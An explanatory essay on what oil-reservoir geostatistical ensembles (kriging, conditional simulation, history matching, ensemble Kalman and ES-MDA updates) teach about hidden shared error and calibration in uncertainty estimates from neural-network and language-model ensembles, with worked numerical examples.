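# What geostatistical ensembles teach about hidden uncertainty in AI predictions

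## Predictions, ranges and the error a range can miss

An ensemble is a set of models whose differing predictions give an idea of how uncertain a forecast is. Oil companies build ensembles of models of underground rock to forecast how much a field will produce. Machine-learning researchers train several neural networks on the same task, or draw several answers from one language model, for much the same reason. In both cases, the members of an ensemble can agree closely and all be wrong. Oil forecasts are useful for studying this problem because they can eventually be checked against measured production.

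### What a reservoir model and a language model predict

An oil reservoir is a body of porous rock, something like a rigid sponge, with oil, gas and water in its pores. A reservoir model divides this body into a three-dimensional grid, often with millions of cells, and gives each cell its own rock properties. The most important are porosity, the share of the rock that is open space, and permeability, the ease with which fluid passes through. A simulator then calculates, one time step after another, how the fluids move from cell to cell and into the wells. In this way it forecasts how much oil, gas and water each well will produce over the coming years and how the underground pressure will change.

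Companies use these forecasts for decisions ranging from adjusting a valve on a single well to whether to develop a field at all (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020, *Production Forecasting*). For the larger decisions, analysts convert forecast production into income and then into net present value, the value today of all the project's future cash flows. Production in the first few years affects that value most. By the time a shortfall in those years appears, the company has already paid for the platform and the wells.

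Much of the uncertainty in such a forecast comes from the rock, because wells touch only a tiny part of a reservoir. *Firebag Casestudy*, a geostatistical study of one oil project, states that nobody can establish the true distribution of rock types, porosity and permeability between widely spaced wells. Modellers use geostatistics, the statistics of quantities that vary from place to place, to generate many complete versions of the rock. The study treats these versions, called realizations, as equally probable. Flow simulations on some of them give a range of production figures instead of a single number.

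A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33 and other words get less. To produce text, the computer picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

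Language models answer questions in the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then, after "Charles", to "Darwin". These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training on a vast body of text so that the model predicts the next token well. Developers then train the model further on questions with answers and on other instructions.

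Because the pick is random, one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A token's probability also differs from the chance that the finished answer is true. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct replies to the same question, yet each requires different predictions about the next word. A model could divide its probability among the three without any uncertainty about the capital of France.

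### Ranges, coverage and calibration

A forecaster can express uncertainty about a quantity with three values, called the P10, P50 and P90. The outcome should have a 10% chance of falling below the P10, a 50% chance of falling below the P50 and a 90% chance of falling below the P90. The P10 is therefore the low case, and the outcome should have an 80% chance of falling between the P10 and the P90.

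Much of the oil industry swaps these labels without changing the estimates themselves. In the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), an industry standard, P90 is the low estimate because there should be at least a 90% probability that the quantity recovered will equal or exceed it. Norwegian guidelines also prefer P90 for the low estimate, but Bratvold and colleagues use P10 for it in their analysis of Norwegian fields.

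Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. For ranges from P10 to P90, it should be close to 80%. Calibration is the broader idea that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner explain it with a system that checks eye scans for retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, 50% of the scans it rates as having a 50% chance of disease show a diseased retina, as do 80% of those it rates at 80%. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though neither is likely to have it.

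Both measures need a set of forecasts. A single outcome outside an 80% range proves very little, since one in five should land there.

Forecasts can fail in two ways that people often run together. Overconfidence means that the ranges are too narrow for the outcomes observed. Optimism means that the central estimate is too favourable. Suppose that each of three forecasters makes ten forecasts, for ten different oil fields, and that every forecast happens to be the same: a P10 of 80, a P50 of 100 and a P90 of 120, in millions of barrels. The fields then produce these amounts:

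| Forecaster | Ten outcomes | Average outcome | Outcomes inside 80 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 74, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, 116, 126 | 100 | 8 |
| Overconfident | 60, 71, 75, 90, 98, 103, 112, 125, 129, 137 | 100 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 59, 69, 75, 79, 83, 87, 91, 95, 101, 111 | 85 | 6 |

The overconfident forecaster is right on average, but three outcomes fall below the range and three above it. Moving the range up or down would not help much, because no range of the same width contains more than six of the ten outcomes. A wider range, from 70 to 130, contains eight. The optimistic forecaster's range is about the right width, but its centre is 15 too high. All four misses are below the range, and moving it down to 65 to 105 would capture eight outcomes.

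Optimism also lowers coverage, so low coverage alone does not identify the fault. One has to look at where the misses fall. Ten cases are also very few. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have six or fewer inside the range about 12% of the time, but four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Forecasters can have both faults, as Norwegian operators did in the record that Bratvold and colleagues examined.

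### Chance in the world and missing knowledge

A range can be wide because the outcome is partly a matter of chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the forecaster lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) distinguish the two by what could reduce them. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the outcome once the inputs to a prediction are given, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the forecaster has to estimate how the outcome depends on the inputs, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

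When a fair coin is tossed, the only uncertainty comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no extra context or training data would let a language model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. If the coin might be bent, the probability of heads is also uncertain, but a few hundred tosses would remove most of that uncertainty.

Uncertainty about the rock in a particular reservoir is missing knowledge, because the rock has one arrangement and drilling everywhere would reveal it. Begg, Bratvold and Welsh (2014), in *Uncertainty vs. variability*, warn engineers not to confuse such uncertainty with variability. Porosity varies from place to place within a reservoir, and average porosity varies from one reservoir to another. Engineers can observe how often each value occurs. Uncertainty about the average porosity of one particular reservoir,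 however, concerns a single true value. Engineers draw both as distributions, so they are tempted to use a curve of observed frequencies where they need a distribution that expresses their own uncertainty.

Begg and colleagues argue that no probability distribution for an unknown event is objectively right. A distribution can only be consistent with the assessor's information, so two teams can legitimately hold different probabilities for the same field. The range from P10 to P90 therefore depends on both what the team knows and what it assumes, and a reader can't separate the two from the P10, P50 and P90 values alone.

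The division is less clean for language models. A request to name a European capital has dozens of right answers, so varied replies are no sign of ignorance. But if a model's replies vary when it is asked what year a minor composer died, it probably lacks the fact, because only one answer is right. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models, because it can hide whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the input or from deficiencies in what the model has learned. The objection is fair and important for repairing a model, but the crude division is still useful for judging what a set of predictions can reveal.

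Uncertainty from missing knowledge is harder to see than uncertainty from chance. Repeated measurements under the same conditions give varying results, and their spread provides an estimate of the uncertainty from chance. Missing knowledge often concerns places where nobody took a measurement, such as the rock between two wells, so there are no results to compare. To measure the resulting error directly, a forecaster would need the true answer, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

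An ensemble can also report error caused by missing knowledge as random noise. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with artificial data, generated around a curve so that they knew both its true shape and the amount of noise. The left side of the curve was hard to learn but had almost no noise, while the right side was easy to learn but had heavy noise. They then trained a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that start from different random settings and learn from the same data. Each network predicted both the curve and the amount of noise around it. On the left, the networks failed to fit the curve but made similar predictions of it, and their noise estimates rose to account for the errors. Anyone who relied on the output would have wrongly concluded that the data there were noisy and that the networks had learned the curve well.

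### Spread and shared error

Five thermometers from the same faulty batch hang in a room where the true temperature is 20.0 degrees. They read 21.9, 22.0, 22.0, 22.0 and 22.1. Because the readings agree to within 0.2 degrees, someone who sees only them might report 22.0 with great confidence, which would be two degrees too high.

The example contains the two parts of error that matter for any ensemble. Spread is how far the members differ from one another. Shared error is the error that all of them make together. Krogh and Vedelsby proved an exact relation of this kind in 1994, which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take as their starting point. With the terms rearranged, it reads:

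average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + average squared distance of the members from their mean

For the thermometers, the average squared error is 4.004. The squared error of the mean accounts for 4 of this, and the spread accounts for 0.004. Anyone can calculate the spread from the five readings, but calculating the squared error of the mean, which is 99.9% of the total here, requires the true temperature.

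In a small ensemble, the error of the mean includes both the shared error and what remains of the members' individual errors after averaging. If the individual errors are independent, their contribution to the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of members, so a hundred members leave a hundredth of what one would. Adding members does not reduce the shared error, so the average of a thousand thermometers from the faulty batch would be very precise but still off by the error they share.

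The formula applies to squared error and a plain average. Wood and colleagues prove similar formulas for several other measures of error, including one commonly used to train classifiers. No such formula is available when an answer counts only as right or wrong, and the effect of disagreement then depends on what the right answers are. This applies to much of what people ask language models, but the central difficulty is the same because five identical wrong answers still have no spread.

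Adding a sixth thermometer of a different make, which correctly reads 20.0 degrees, raises the standard deviation of the readings from 0.06 to 0.75 degrees. An attentive observer would then know that something is wrong, but not which instrument to blame, and a majority vote would still favour the faulty batch. Putting one of the original five in melting ice, where it should read zero, would settle the matter, because it tests the thermometer against a known answer.

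Reservoir models and neural networks can have the same problem as the faulty batch. *Firebag Casestudy* treats the difference between realizations as a measure of geological uncertainty. That is reasonable for whatever the modellers allowed to vary, but if every realization rests on the same mistaken account of how the rock formed, the mistake adds nothing to the differences. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data and usually their design. To estimate what the shared data can hide, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the same artificial source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across those 200 networks than an ordinary ensemble of ten, all trained on one dataset, had indicated. Later measurements found that language models from different developers also share some mistakes.

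Spread can still be useful, and Google PAIR's 2023 interactive article *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* explains when. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits may label a picture of a shoe as a "2" with complete confidence. Training places few constraints on what a network does with inputs unlike its training data, so networks with different starting points tend to give different, confident answers to such inputs, and their disagreement serves as a warning. But Google PAIR also shows that the pattern of disagreement depends heavily on the design the networks share, and Rudner and Toner note that all the members of an ensemble may give the same incorrect answer to some inputs. They conclude that ensembles often provide good estimates of uncertainty, but that nobody should rely on them where a missed failure would be unacceptable.

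Researchers disagree about how far this limits the use of spread. Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimates of missing knowledge are fundamentally incomplete because the methods that produce them have no access to the truth and so cannot include shared error. A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), accepts much of this and offers a proof that the spread of a model with calibrated uncertainty estimates cannot encode bias, the statistical term for systematic error. It still maintains that a user can trust such a model locally, as long as the calibration holds. That condition is important because establishing it takes evidence from outside the spread. For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of missing knowledge as a lower bound and assessing systematic error separately, with expert judgement or data held back from training.

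On that advice, a wide spread is a reason for caution, but a narrow one may mean either that the members are accurate or that they all depend on the same mistake. Which it is depends on what varied from one member to the next and what stayed the same. For an ensemble of rock models, a group of neural networks or a hundred answers from one chatbot, we therefore need to ask which ways of producing many predictions reveal missing knowledge and which only repeat one assumption.

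## Why one best-estimate reservoir model misleads

### One model and a margin

For decades, oil companies usually dealt with uncertainty about the rock by building the one model their engineers thought most likely, called the base case, and forecasting from it. *Study Identifies the Seven Wastes of Reservoir Modeling Projects*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, describes this approach as a single best guess at the reservoir's unknown properties. One of the researchers behind the Norwegian study by Bratvold and colleagues worked on forecasts for a major new field in the mid-1980s, when nobody there spoke of uncertainty. The forecast gave one value for each year of the field's 10-to-30-year life, "often in double precision", which means to about sixteen significant digits. In 2020, Bratvold and colleagues still called the base case common practice.

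Once a field has produced for a while, engineers can simulate those years, compare the results with the measured rates and pressures, and change the model until the two agree. This is called history matching, and engineers long did it by hand. Oil & Gas Journal's *History matching helps validate reservoir simulation models* recommends starting with the liquid produced by the whole field, which helps to determine the total pore volume and the strength of the aquifer, the water-bearing rock connected to the reservoir. Engineers then match the proportions of oil, gas and water and, eventually, the output of individual wells.

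If a well in the model produces too little water, an engineer can raise the permeability around it until it produces enough. *Rapid Construction of Ensembles of High-resolution Reservoir Models Constrained to Production Data* warns that such changes often make the model geologically unrealistic, even though it reproduces the production data.

To allow for uncertainty, a team might put a rule-of-thumb margin around the forecast, say 20% either way, or build a low and a high model alongside the base case. A fixed percentage is not based on the particular rock. The central forecast can also be wrong because of how a best estimate fills the space between wells, which has little to do with anyone's judgement.

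### The variogram and kriging

A porosity measurement is a better guide to the rock ten metres away than to the rock a kilometre away. The variogram measures how quickly this resemblance fades. To calculate it, a modeller takes all pairs of measurements that lie about a distance h apart, squares the difference within each pair, averages the squares and halves the result:

γ(h) = ½ × average of (z₁ − z₂)²

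The variogram usually rises with distance and then levels off at σ², the variance of the property across the reservoir. The distance where it levels off is called the range. Subtracting the variogram from σ² gives the covariance, which is high for close neighbours and zero beyond the range, so points farther apart than that are uncorrelated.

Instruments take readings at close intervals down a single well, so there are plenty of vertical pairs. Four wells make only six horizontal pairs, so the horizontal range is partly a guess. *Coupling geologically consistent geostatistical history matching with parameter uncertainty quantification* (2018) therefore varied the ranges during history matching instead of fixing them. The best matches tended to have short horizontal ranges, but several combinations of parameters fitted the production data equally well.

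Kriging, which takes its name from the South African mining engineer Danie Krige, uses the covariances to estimate the rock between wells. In its simplest form, it assumes that the mean m is known and adds a weighted share of each well's departure from it:

estimate = m + λ₁(z₁ − m) + λ₂(z₂ − m) + …

The weights λ are those that make the expected squared error as small as possible. They solve the equations

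C λ = c

Here c lists the covariance between each well and the point to be estimated, so nearby wells tend to get more weight. C holds the covariances between the wells themselves. It reduces the weight on wells that stand close together, because their readings largely repeat each other. The expected squared error that remains, called the kriging variance, is

σ² − λᵀc

where λᵀc means multiplying each weight by the matching covariance and adding up the products.

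Suppose that porosity averages 20% across a reservoir, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (σ² = 25). Two wells read 28% and 24%, and the modeller wants to estimate the porosity at the midpoint between them. The variogram gives a covariance of 12.5 between each well and the midpoint and 6.25 between the two wells. The wells get equal weights, λ, by symmetry, so 25λ + 6.25λ = 12.5 and λ is 0.4. The estimate is 20 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 4, or 24.8%. The kriging variance is 25 − 10 = 15, a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

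The 10 in that subtraction explains why a kriged map is too smooth. It is the variance the estimates would have across many pairs of wells with the same spacing. Real porosity at the midpoint has a variance of 25. Kriging omits the other 15 because the wells don't show where the highs and lows fall. Far from any well, the weights shrink to zero and the map settles at a flat 20%, although porosity in real sandstone would still vary there.

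The formula for the kriging variance uses only the variogram and the positions of the wells, not the readings. If the readings had been 28% and 12%, the estimate would have been 20% and the variance still 15, although a geologist might well suspect a fault or a change of rock type between two such different wells.

A map of these variances gives the uncertainty at each point separately, but flow depends on how the values at different points combine. Suppose a team builds a low case by giving every cell its own P10 porosity. Each cell has a 10% chance of being that poor, but the chance that a thousand cells are all that poor is normally far smaller. If the team instead draws each cell's value independently, the values vary randomly from cell to cell, and any long channel or barrier disappears. Neither procedure produces plausible rock, though both are consistent with the map of variances.

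### What smoothing does to flow

Imagine three equal blocks of rock in a row, with oil flowing through one after another. Their permeabilities are 100, 100 and 1 millidarcy, the industry's usual unit. The same flow has to pass through every block, so their resistances add up, and the effective permeability of the row is

3 ÷ (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 2.9

The tight block accounts for 98% of the pressure drop. A smoothed map that assigns the average of 67 millidarcies to every block has an effective permeability of 67, about 23 times too high. Modellers often work with the logarithm of permeability, which reduces the error, but averaging the logarithms still gives about 21.5 millidarcies in each block, seven times too high.

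When the blocks lie side by side, the oil can flow through all three in parallel, and 67 is the right average for the total flow. But smoothing still causes an error in timing. Parallel paths of 1, 1 and 100 millidarcies, for example, average 34. The smoothed model gives the correct total flow, but water injected at one end moves through the real fast path about three times as quickly as through the smoothed rock, so the forecast would have water reaching the production well much too late.

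The row of blocks also shows the problem with adding a margin to a best estimate. Suppose the third block's permeability is equally likely to be 100 or 1. The row's effective permeability is then either 100 or 2.9, with an average of about 51. A team that uses the third block's average, 50.5, calculates an effective permeability of 75. A margin of 20% either way gives a range of about 60 to 90, which contains neither possible outcome.

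The central figure of 75 is also too high by nearly half. For blocks in a row, calculating the flow from average permeabilities always gives at least as much flow as calculating it for each possible rock and averaging the results, so a team can produce an optimistic forecast without wishful thinking. In a real reservoir, oil can often flow around a tight patch, which makes the error smaller. But a continuous layer of shale or a sealed fault may block every path.

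### Putting the variability back

Conditional simulation restores the variation that kriging leaves out. A computer first generates a random rock with the right mean and variogram, ignoring the real wells altogether. Because this rock is artificial, its value is known everywhere. The modeller reads it at the positions of the real wells, kriges from those readings as if nothing else were known, and subtracts the kriged map from the artificial rock. The difference is a residual: an example, with a realistic spatial pattern, of what kriging misses when wells stand in those positions. Adding it to the kriged map of the real reservoir gives one realization:

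realization = kriged map of the real data + (artificial rock − kriged map of the artificial rock)

In the porosity example, suppose the artificial rock has porosities of 17% and 21% at the two wells and 22% at the midpoint. Kriging from its two well values gives 20 − 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 19.2%, at the midpoint, so the residual there is 2.8 points. Adding this to the estimate kriged from the measured data gives the realization a midpoint porosity of 24.8 + 2.8 = 27.6%. Kriging reproduces its data exactly, so the residual is zero at the wells and the realization keeps the measured 28% and 24%. Another artificial rock might give a midpoint residual of −3.9 and a porosity of 20.9%. Over many repetitions the midpoint residuals have a variance of 15, which brings the total variance back to 25.

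Each realization has highs and lows that persist over realistic distances, so a simulator can run on it directly. But a realization is only as good as its variogram. A variogram compares points two at a time, so it doesn't determine how the most extreme values connect over long distances, which matters most for rare and severe outcomes.

A realization estimates the value at a single point less accurately than the kriged map does. Its expected squared error is 30, twice the kriging variance, because both the real rock and the simulated rock vary around the kriged estimate. Averaging many realizations produces the smooth kriged map again. To keep the variability, engineers have to simulate flow on each realization before averaging or comparing the results.

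### Why a good match does not pick out the right rock

Production data often does not expose a single model's mistakes, and the three blocks suggest why. Arranged as 100, 100, 1 or 100, 1, 100 or 1, 100, 100, they have exactly the same effective permeability. All three arrangements therefore match a record of past steady flow through the row perfectly, and the record cannot show which block is tight. The arrangements differ once the company drills a new well into the third block, which is poor rock in the first arrangement and good rock in the other two.

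Jonathan Carter, Peter King and colleagues at Imperial College London studied the same difficulty in a small artificial reservoir, now known as the IC fault model. It is a vertical slice through layers of good and poor sand, with a well injecting water on one side and a well producing oil on the other. A fault between the wells has shifted the layers. Only three numbers are unknown: the fault's throw (the vertical distance of the shift), from 0 to 60 feet; the permeability of the good sand, from 100 to 200 millidarcies; and the permeability of the poor sand, from 0 to 50 millidarcies. Changing the throw by a few feet can change which layers touch across the fault, and therefore the water's route.

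In *Errors in History Matching* (2004), Tavassoli, Carter and King simulated many versions of this reservoir and chose one as the truth. A model that closely matched its production could still have poor estimates of the three parameters, and could therefore forecast poorly. In *An analysis of history matching errors* (2005), they then varied one parameter at a time while holding the other two fixed.

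*Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (Carter, Ballester and colleagues, 2006) challenged engineers' usual assumption that a bad forecast from a matched model means the model needs improving. In the experiment, as described in Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, Carter declared one version of a simulated oil field to be the truth and generated three years of production from it, so both the physics and the data were perfect. Carter then discarded the parameters and tried to recover them by standard matching methods, expecting this to be easy. Many different sets of parameters fitted the three years, and the matched model forecast the later years very badly. Even tiny flaws in the model or the data made the forecasts far worse.

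The IC fault model has since become a standard test for history matching, with a stored library of 159,661 runs whose parameters were sampled at random across their allowed ranges. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020) used it to test emulators, which are cheap statistical approximations of a simulator. The method started from 60 runs and added 30 at a time. Its approximation improved for two of the three quantities it had to match, but improved little for the oil rate at month 36. A reservoir's behavior can therefore depend on its unknowns in a very complicated way even when there are only three of them.

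Carter told Scientific American that any model that needs calibrating would be in the same situation. One small reservoir with an awkward fault can't establish a claim that broad, and later work from Imperial College found conditions under which a match is informative. Tabassum Tinni (2020), in *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models*, began with the IC fault model and then studied two- and three-dimensional reservoirs with randomly varying permeability. Forecasts were generally good if injected water had already reached the production well during the matching period, in both the true reservoir and the model. This makes sense because the arrival of water depends on the path between the wells, whereas earlier production may reveal little about that path. The link between match and forecast also depended on how variable the rock was and on the length of the matching and forecast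 periods. Some moderately bad matches still gave good forecasts.

Larger models can fit the same past data in far more ways. In *Identification of flow-relevant structural features in history matching*, Kahrobaei (2016) measured how much this freedom could change a reservoir's predicted financial value. The thesis used the Egg model, an artificial reservoir of winding, permeable channels with 18,553 active grid cells and twelve wells. Eighteen months of production provided 288 error-free measurements. Once a model matched them, an algorithm altered its permeabilities to minimize the net present value of the next four and a half years, and then to maximize it, while keeping the match almost unchanged. The two results were 63% below and 63% above their average, so one model predicted more than four times the future value of the other, and the production data gave almost no reason to prefer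 either.

In a second artificial field, Brugge, with 60,048 active cells and ten years of history, the higher value for the following twenty years exceeded the lower by only 19.5%. Adding seismic surveys that showed how the oil and water had moved narrowed the gap, and adding prior information about the rock narrowed it further. These figures are not probability ranges, because the algorithm searched for extremes, and the searches that used production data alone did not require the altered rock to be geologically likely. But the algorithm might also have missed more extreme models. Even so, an engineer who stops at the first good match cannot tell from the match alone where in such a gap the model lies.

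History matching is still worth doing because it rules out models that contradict past data. JPT's *Reservoir characterization* accepts that a good match does not ensure a reliable forecast, but calls forecasting without a reasonable match "most certainly temerarious (and probably meaningless)". It is a mistake, though, to treat one model that matches the data as the only one that could. Ensemble methods keep many models and adjust them all to the data.

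### The case for the base case

For a long time, the most practical argument for a single model was that matching one by hand takes so much work that nobody would willingly do it a hundred times. Computers have weakened this argument but not removed it. Finding the two extreme Brugge models took Kahrobaei 200 pairs of simulations at an average of 786 seconds a pair, or almost 44 hours if run one after another. GEO ExPro's *Exploring Uncertainty in Subsurface Modelling and Forecasting* notes that single models have grown so complex that projects routinely last many months, and estimates that a first ensemble, built from a simpler starting model, takes weeks. The article's illustrations come from Resoptima, which sells ensemble software, so its timings may favour ensembles.

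A single model is also easier to discuss. Geologists and engineers can look at the same fault, argue about whether it leaks and trace the effect on a particular well. This is harder with a hundred models, and their average can't replace them because averaging restores the smoothness that simulation was meant to remove.

The geological argument for a base case is even stronger, because building one forces a team to explain how the rock formed and why a channel or a shale layer should continue from one well to the next. Without that explanation, random simulation can produce hundreds of rock models that no river or sea would have laid down. The GEO ExPro article favours ensembles but says that they too need a starting hypothesis about the geology, and that the error is treating an educated guess as a fact. It also reports that the methods developed to quantify uncertainty did not significantly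 improve forecasts, and Bratvold and colleagues found no lasting improvement in Norway as those methods spread.

A good base case is the right tool for some questions, such as estimating a reservoir's total pore volume. The total is a sum over the reservoir's cells, so highs and lows cancel, and a smooth map gives an unbiased estimate. The highs and lows no longer cancel when oil has to flow through those cells to reach a well, so a team also needs to know how they might be arranged.

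## How an ensemble of reservoir models is built and fitted to data

To build an ensemble, engineers draw many models of the rock at random, often about a hundred. They simulate production from each one and adjust them all to fit the field's measured production.

A typical case from 2025 is Field S, about 150 km off the coast of Terengganu in Malaysia. The company plans to drill up to 30 infill wells (new wells among the existing ones) over five years. Its engineers built 100 models of the field to support the plan.

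### From uncertain inputs to a range of forecasts

A team starts by listing what it doesn't know and giving each item a probability distribution. For Field S, the list included rock properties, the layout of rock types, the depths of the boundaries between fluids, and how the fluids respond to pressure and temperature.

The distributions can be very simple. *Data-Space Inversion with Ensemble Smoother* (Lima, Emerick and Ortiz, 2019) describes UNISIM-I-H, a test problem based on the Namorado field in Brazil. One of its uncertain inputs is a factor that multiplies the vertical permeability of the whole model. The factor has a triangular distribution from 0 to 3 that peaks at 1.5. Another input is the depth of the boundary between oil and water in one part of the field, which lies between 3,169 and 3,179 metres.

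Measurements from wells help with these choices. But companies prefer to drill where they expect good rock, so well data can make the reservoir look better than it is, as *Coupling geologically consistent geostatistical history matching with parameter uncertainty quantification* notes. Realizations drawn with one fixed variogram leave out uncertainty about the variogram itself and about larger questions of geology.

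A computer next draws a value from each distribution and fills in the rock properties by conditional simulation, so that every realization agrees with the measurements at the wells. A hundred of these realizations make up the prior ensemble, called "prior" because the team has not yet used the production data. A flow simulator then computes the field's past production for each realization.

At Field S, the engineers fitted the members to past production with an ensemble Kalman smoother. This algorithm compares the simulated production of all the members with the measurements and then adjusts every member to produce the posterior ensemble. Uncertainty fell most near the existing production wells, which makes sense because the data come from oil and water that flowed through the rock there.

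Finally, the team runs the fitted models forward in time and sorts the forecasts. With 100 members, the tenth-lowest forecast is a rough estimate of the 10th percentile (P10). Even if the members are independent draws from the right distribution, the tenth-lowest could easily lie anywhere from the 5th to the 16th percentile of that distribution. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in the ensemble.

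The Field S engineers picked three models, with P10, P50 and P90 cumulative production, and used them to forecast the results of different drilling plans. This saves computing time, but *Guideline for Ensemble Data Sharing* (Hatløy, Haukås and colleagues, 2025) warns that a realization with the P50 of one quantity will not represent the P50 of another, such as net present value. A model's rank can also change when new wells reach rock that has not yet affected production.

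Hatløy and colleagues wrote their guideline for FORCE, a forum where oil companies and Norwegian authorities cooperate. They ask the company that operates a field to tell its partners which geological concept the ensemble rests on, what distributions it gave the inputs, how much error it allowed in the data and how it selected any subset of members. They also suggest blind tests, in which a team withholds some measured production data from the algorithm and checks the forecasts against it. But they explicitly say that the guideline is not a best-practice guide for building ensembles. The industry has known about ensembles since the late 1980s, and there is still considerable debate about how to build them.

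### The ensemble Kalman update

In principle, engineers could fit the models with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from data. The standard way to apply it to complicated models is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk among possible models that visits the more probable ones more often. But MCMC often needs at least 10,000 simulations, according to *Ensemble Kalman Inversion for Geothermal Reservoir Modelling* (de Beer, Bjarkason and colleagues, 2024), a study of reservoirs of hot water and steam. One simulation of such a reservoir can take hours or days, and even at an hour each, 10,000 run one after another would take more than a year. The paper's ensemble method needed about a thousand simulations at most, and all the ensemble members can run at the same time.

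The method goes back to the ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994 and which oceanographers and weather forecasters also use. A single unknown is enough to show the principle. Suppose that the average permeability around a well has a prior mean of 100 millidarcies and a variance of 400. A well test, which estimates permeability from changes in pressure, gives 120 with an error variance of 100. The update moves the mean towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain:

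gain = 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8

new mean = 100 + 0.8 × (120 − 100) = 116

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80

An ensemble method does this member by member. For a member with a permeability of 80, the algorithm adds a random error, say −7, to the measurement of 120, giving 113. It then moves the member 80% of the way from 80 to 113, to 106.4. Without the random errors, the members would end up too close together. If every member moved 80% of the way towards 120, the distances between them would shrink to a fifth and the variance to 16. The random errors, which have a variance of 100, add the missing 64 (0.8² × 100).

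A real reservoir model has thousands of unknowns or more, and production data measure none of them directly. The update for member j is then, in the form given by Emerick (2018), in *Analysis of Geometric Selection of the Data-Error Covariance Inflation for ES-MDA*,

new mⱼ = mⱼ + C_md (C_dd + α C_e)⁻¹ (d_obs + eⱼ − g(mⱼ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- mⱼ is the list of uncertain inputs in member j, such as the permeability of every cell.
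- g(mⱼ) is the production that the simulator calculates from those inputs, and d_obs is the measured production.
- C_e is the covariance matrix of the data errors. It holds the variance of each error and shows which errors tend to occur together.
- α is a number that inflates the data errors. In a single update it is 1.
- eⱼ is a list of random errors for member j, drawn with covariance α C_e.
- C_dd holds the covariances of the simulated data with one another, and C_md those of the inputs with the simulated data.
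- The exponent −1 marks the inverse of a matrix, which plays the part of division.

The algorithm estimates C_md and C_dd from the members. For each pair of quantities, it multiplies each member's departures from the ensemble means, sums the products over all N members and divides by N − 1. The differences between members supply the information about how the simulator responds to a change in each cell, so nobody has to work that out separately.

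C_md also lets a measurement change the estimates for rock that no well has touched. Suppose a distant layer has a mean permeability of 60 and a variance of 400, and its covariance with the permeability around the tested well is 200. Its gain is 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4, so the well test raises its mean by 8, to 68, and lowers its variance by 200² ÷ 500, or 80, to 320. If the covariance is real, the team has learned something about the distant layer from the test.

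The update agrees exactly with Bayes' rule only if the simulator's output is a linear function of the inputs, the prior and the errors are normally distributed, and the ensemble is infinitely large. If either of the first two conditions fails, even an infinite ensemble will generally give a somewhat different distribution, as de Beer and colleagues stress.

### Using the same data more than once

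A reservoir's production depends on its permeability in a strongly nonlinear way, so a single large correction based on the prior ensemble's average response can overshoot or leave the models with a poor match. In 2013, Alexandre Emerick and Albert Reynolds published the ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation (ES-MDA), which makes several smaller corrections and reruns the simulations after each one. A smoother uses the whole production record at once, whereas a filter usually processes it in time order.

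Because every step uses the same data, each has to give them less weight. The inflation factors α therefore have to satisfy the condition

1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/αₙ = 1

where n is the number of steps. A common choice is four steps with α = 4. With 100 members, this takes 400 simulations for the updates and another 100 for the forecasts.

For the well test, α = 4 raises the error variance from 100 to 400. The table compares four steps at the raised variance with four at the original variance, all using the same measurement.

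| Steps completed | Mean, inflated errors | Variance, inflated errors | Mean, no inflation | Variance, no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 116 | 80 |
| 2 | 113.3 | 133.3 | 117.8 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 115 | 100 | 118.5 | 30.8 |
| 4 | 116 | 80 | 118.8 | 23.5 |

The inflated steps give the same mean and variance as the single update. Without inflation, the calculation treats one well test as four independent tests that all read 120. Its P10 to P90 range is 112.6 to 125.0, when it should be 104.5 to 127.5. The narrower range should have an 80% chance of containing the true permeability, but it has only about a 49% chance.

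Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) compared both approaches with an exact Bayesian calculation in *Evaluation of ensemble methods for quantifying uncertainties in steady-state CFD applications* (CFD is computational fluid dynamics). Their test problem had one unknown, x, and a model whose output was 1 + sin(πx) plus a small random error. This was simple enough for them to find the correct distribution with 100 million MCMC samples.

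An ensemble Kalman method that reused the data without inflating the errors greatly underestimated the variance, even with a million members. With 100 members, the peak of its distribution was about three times too high, so the standard deviation was roughly a third of what it should have been. Multiple data assimilation with 30 steps and inflated errors agreed well with MCMC when it had a million members. With 100 members, it was less accurate but still satisfactory.

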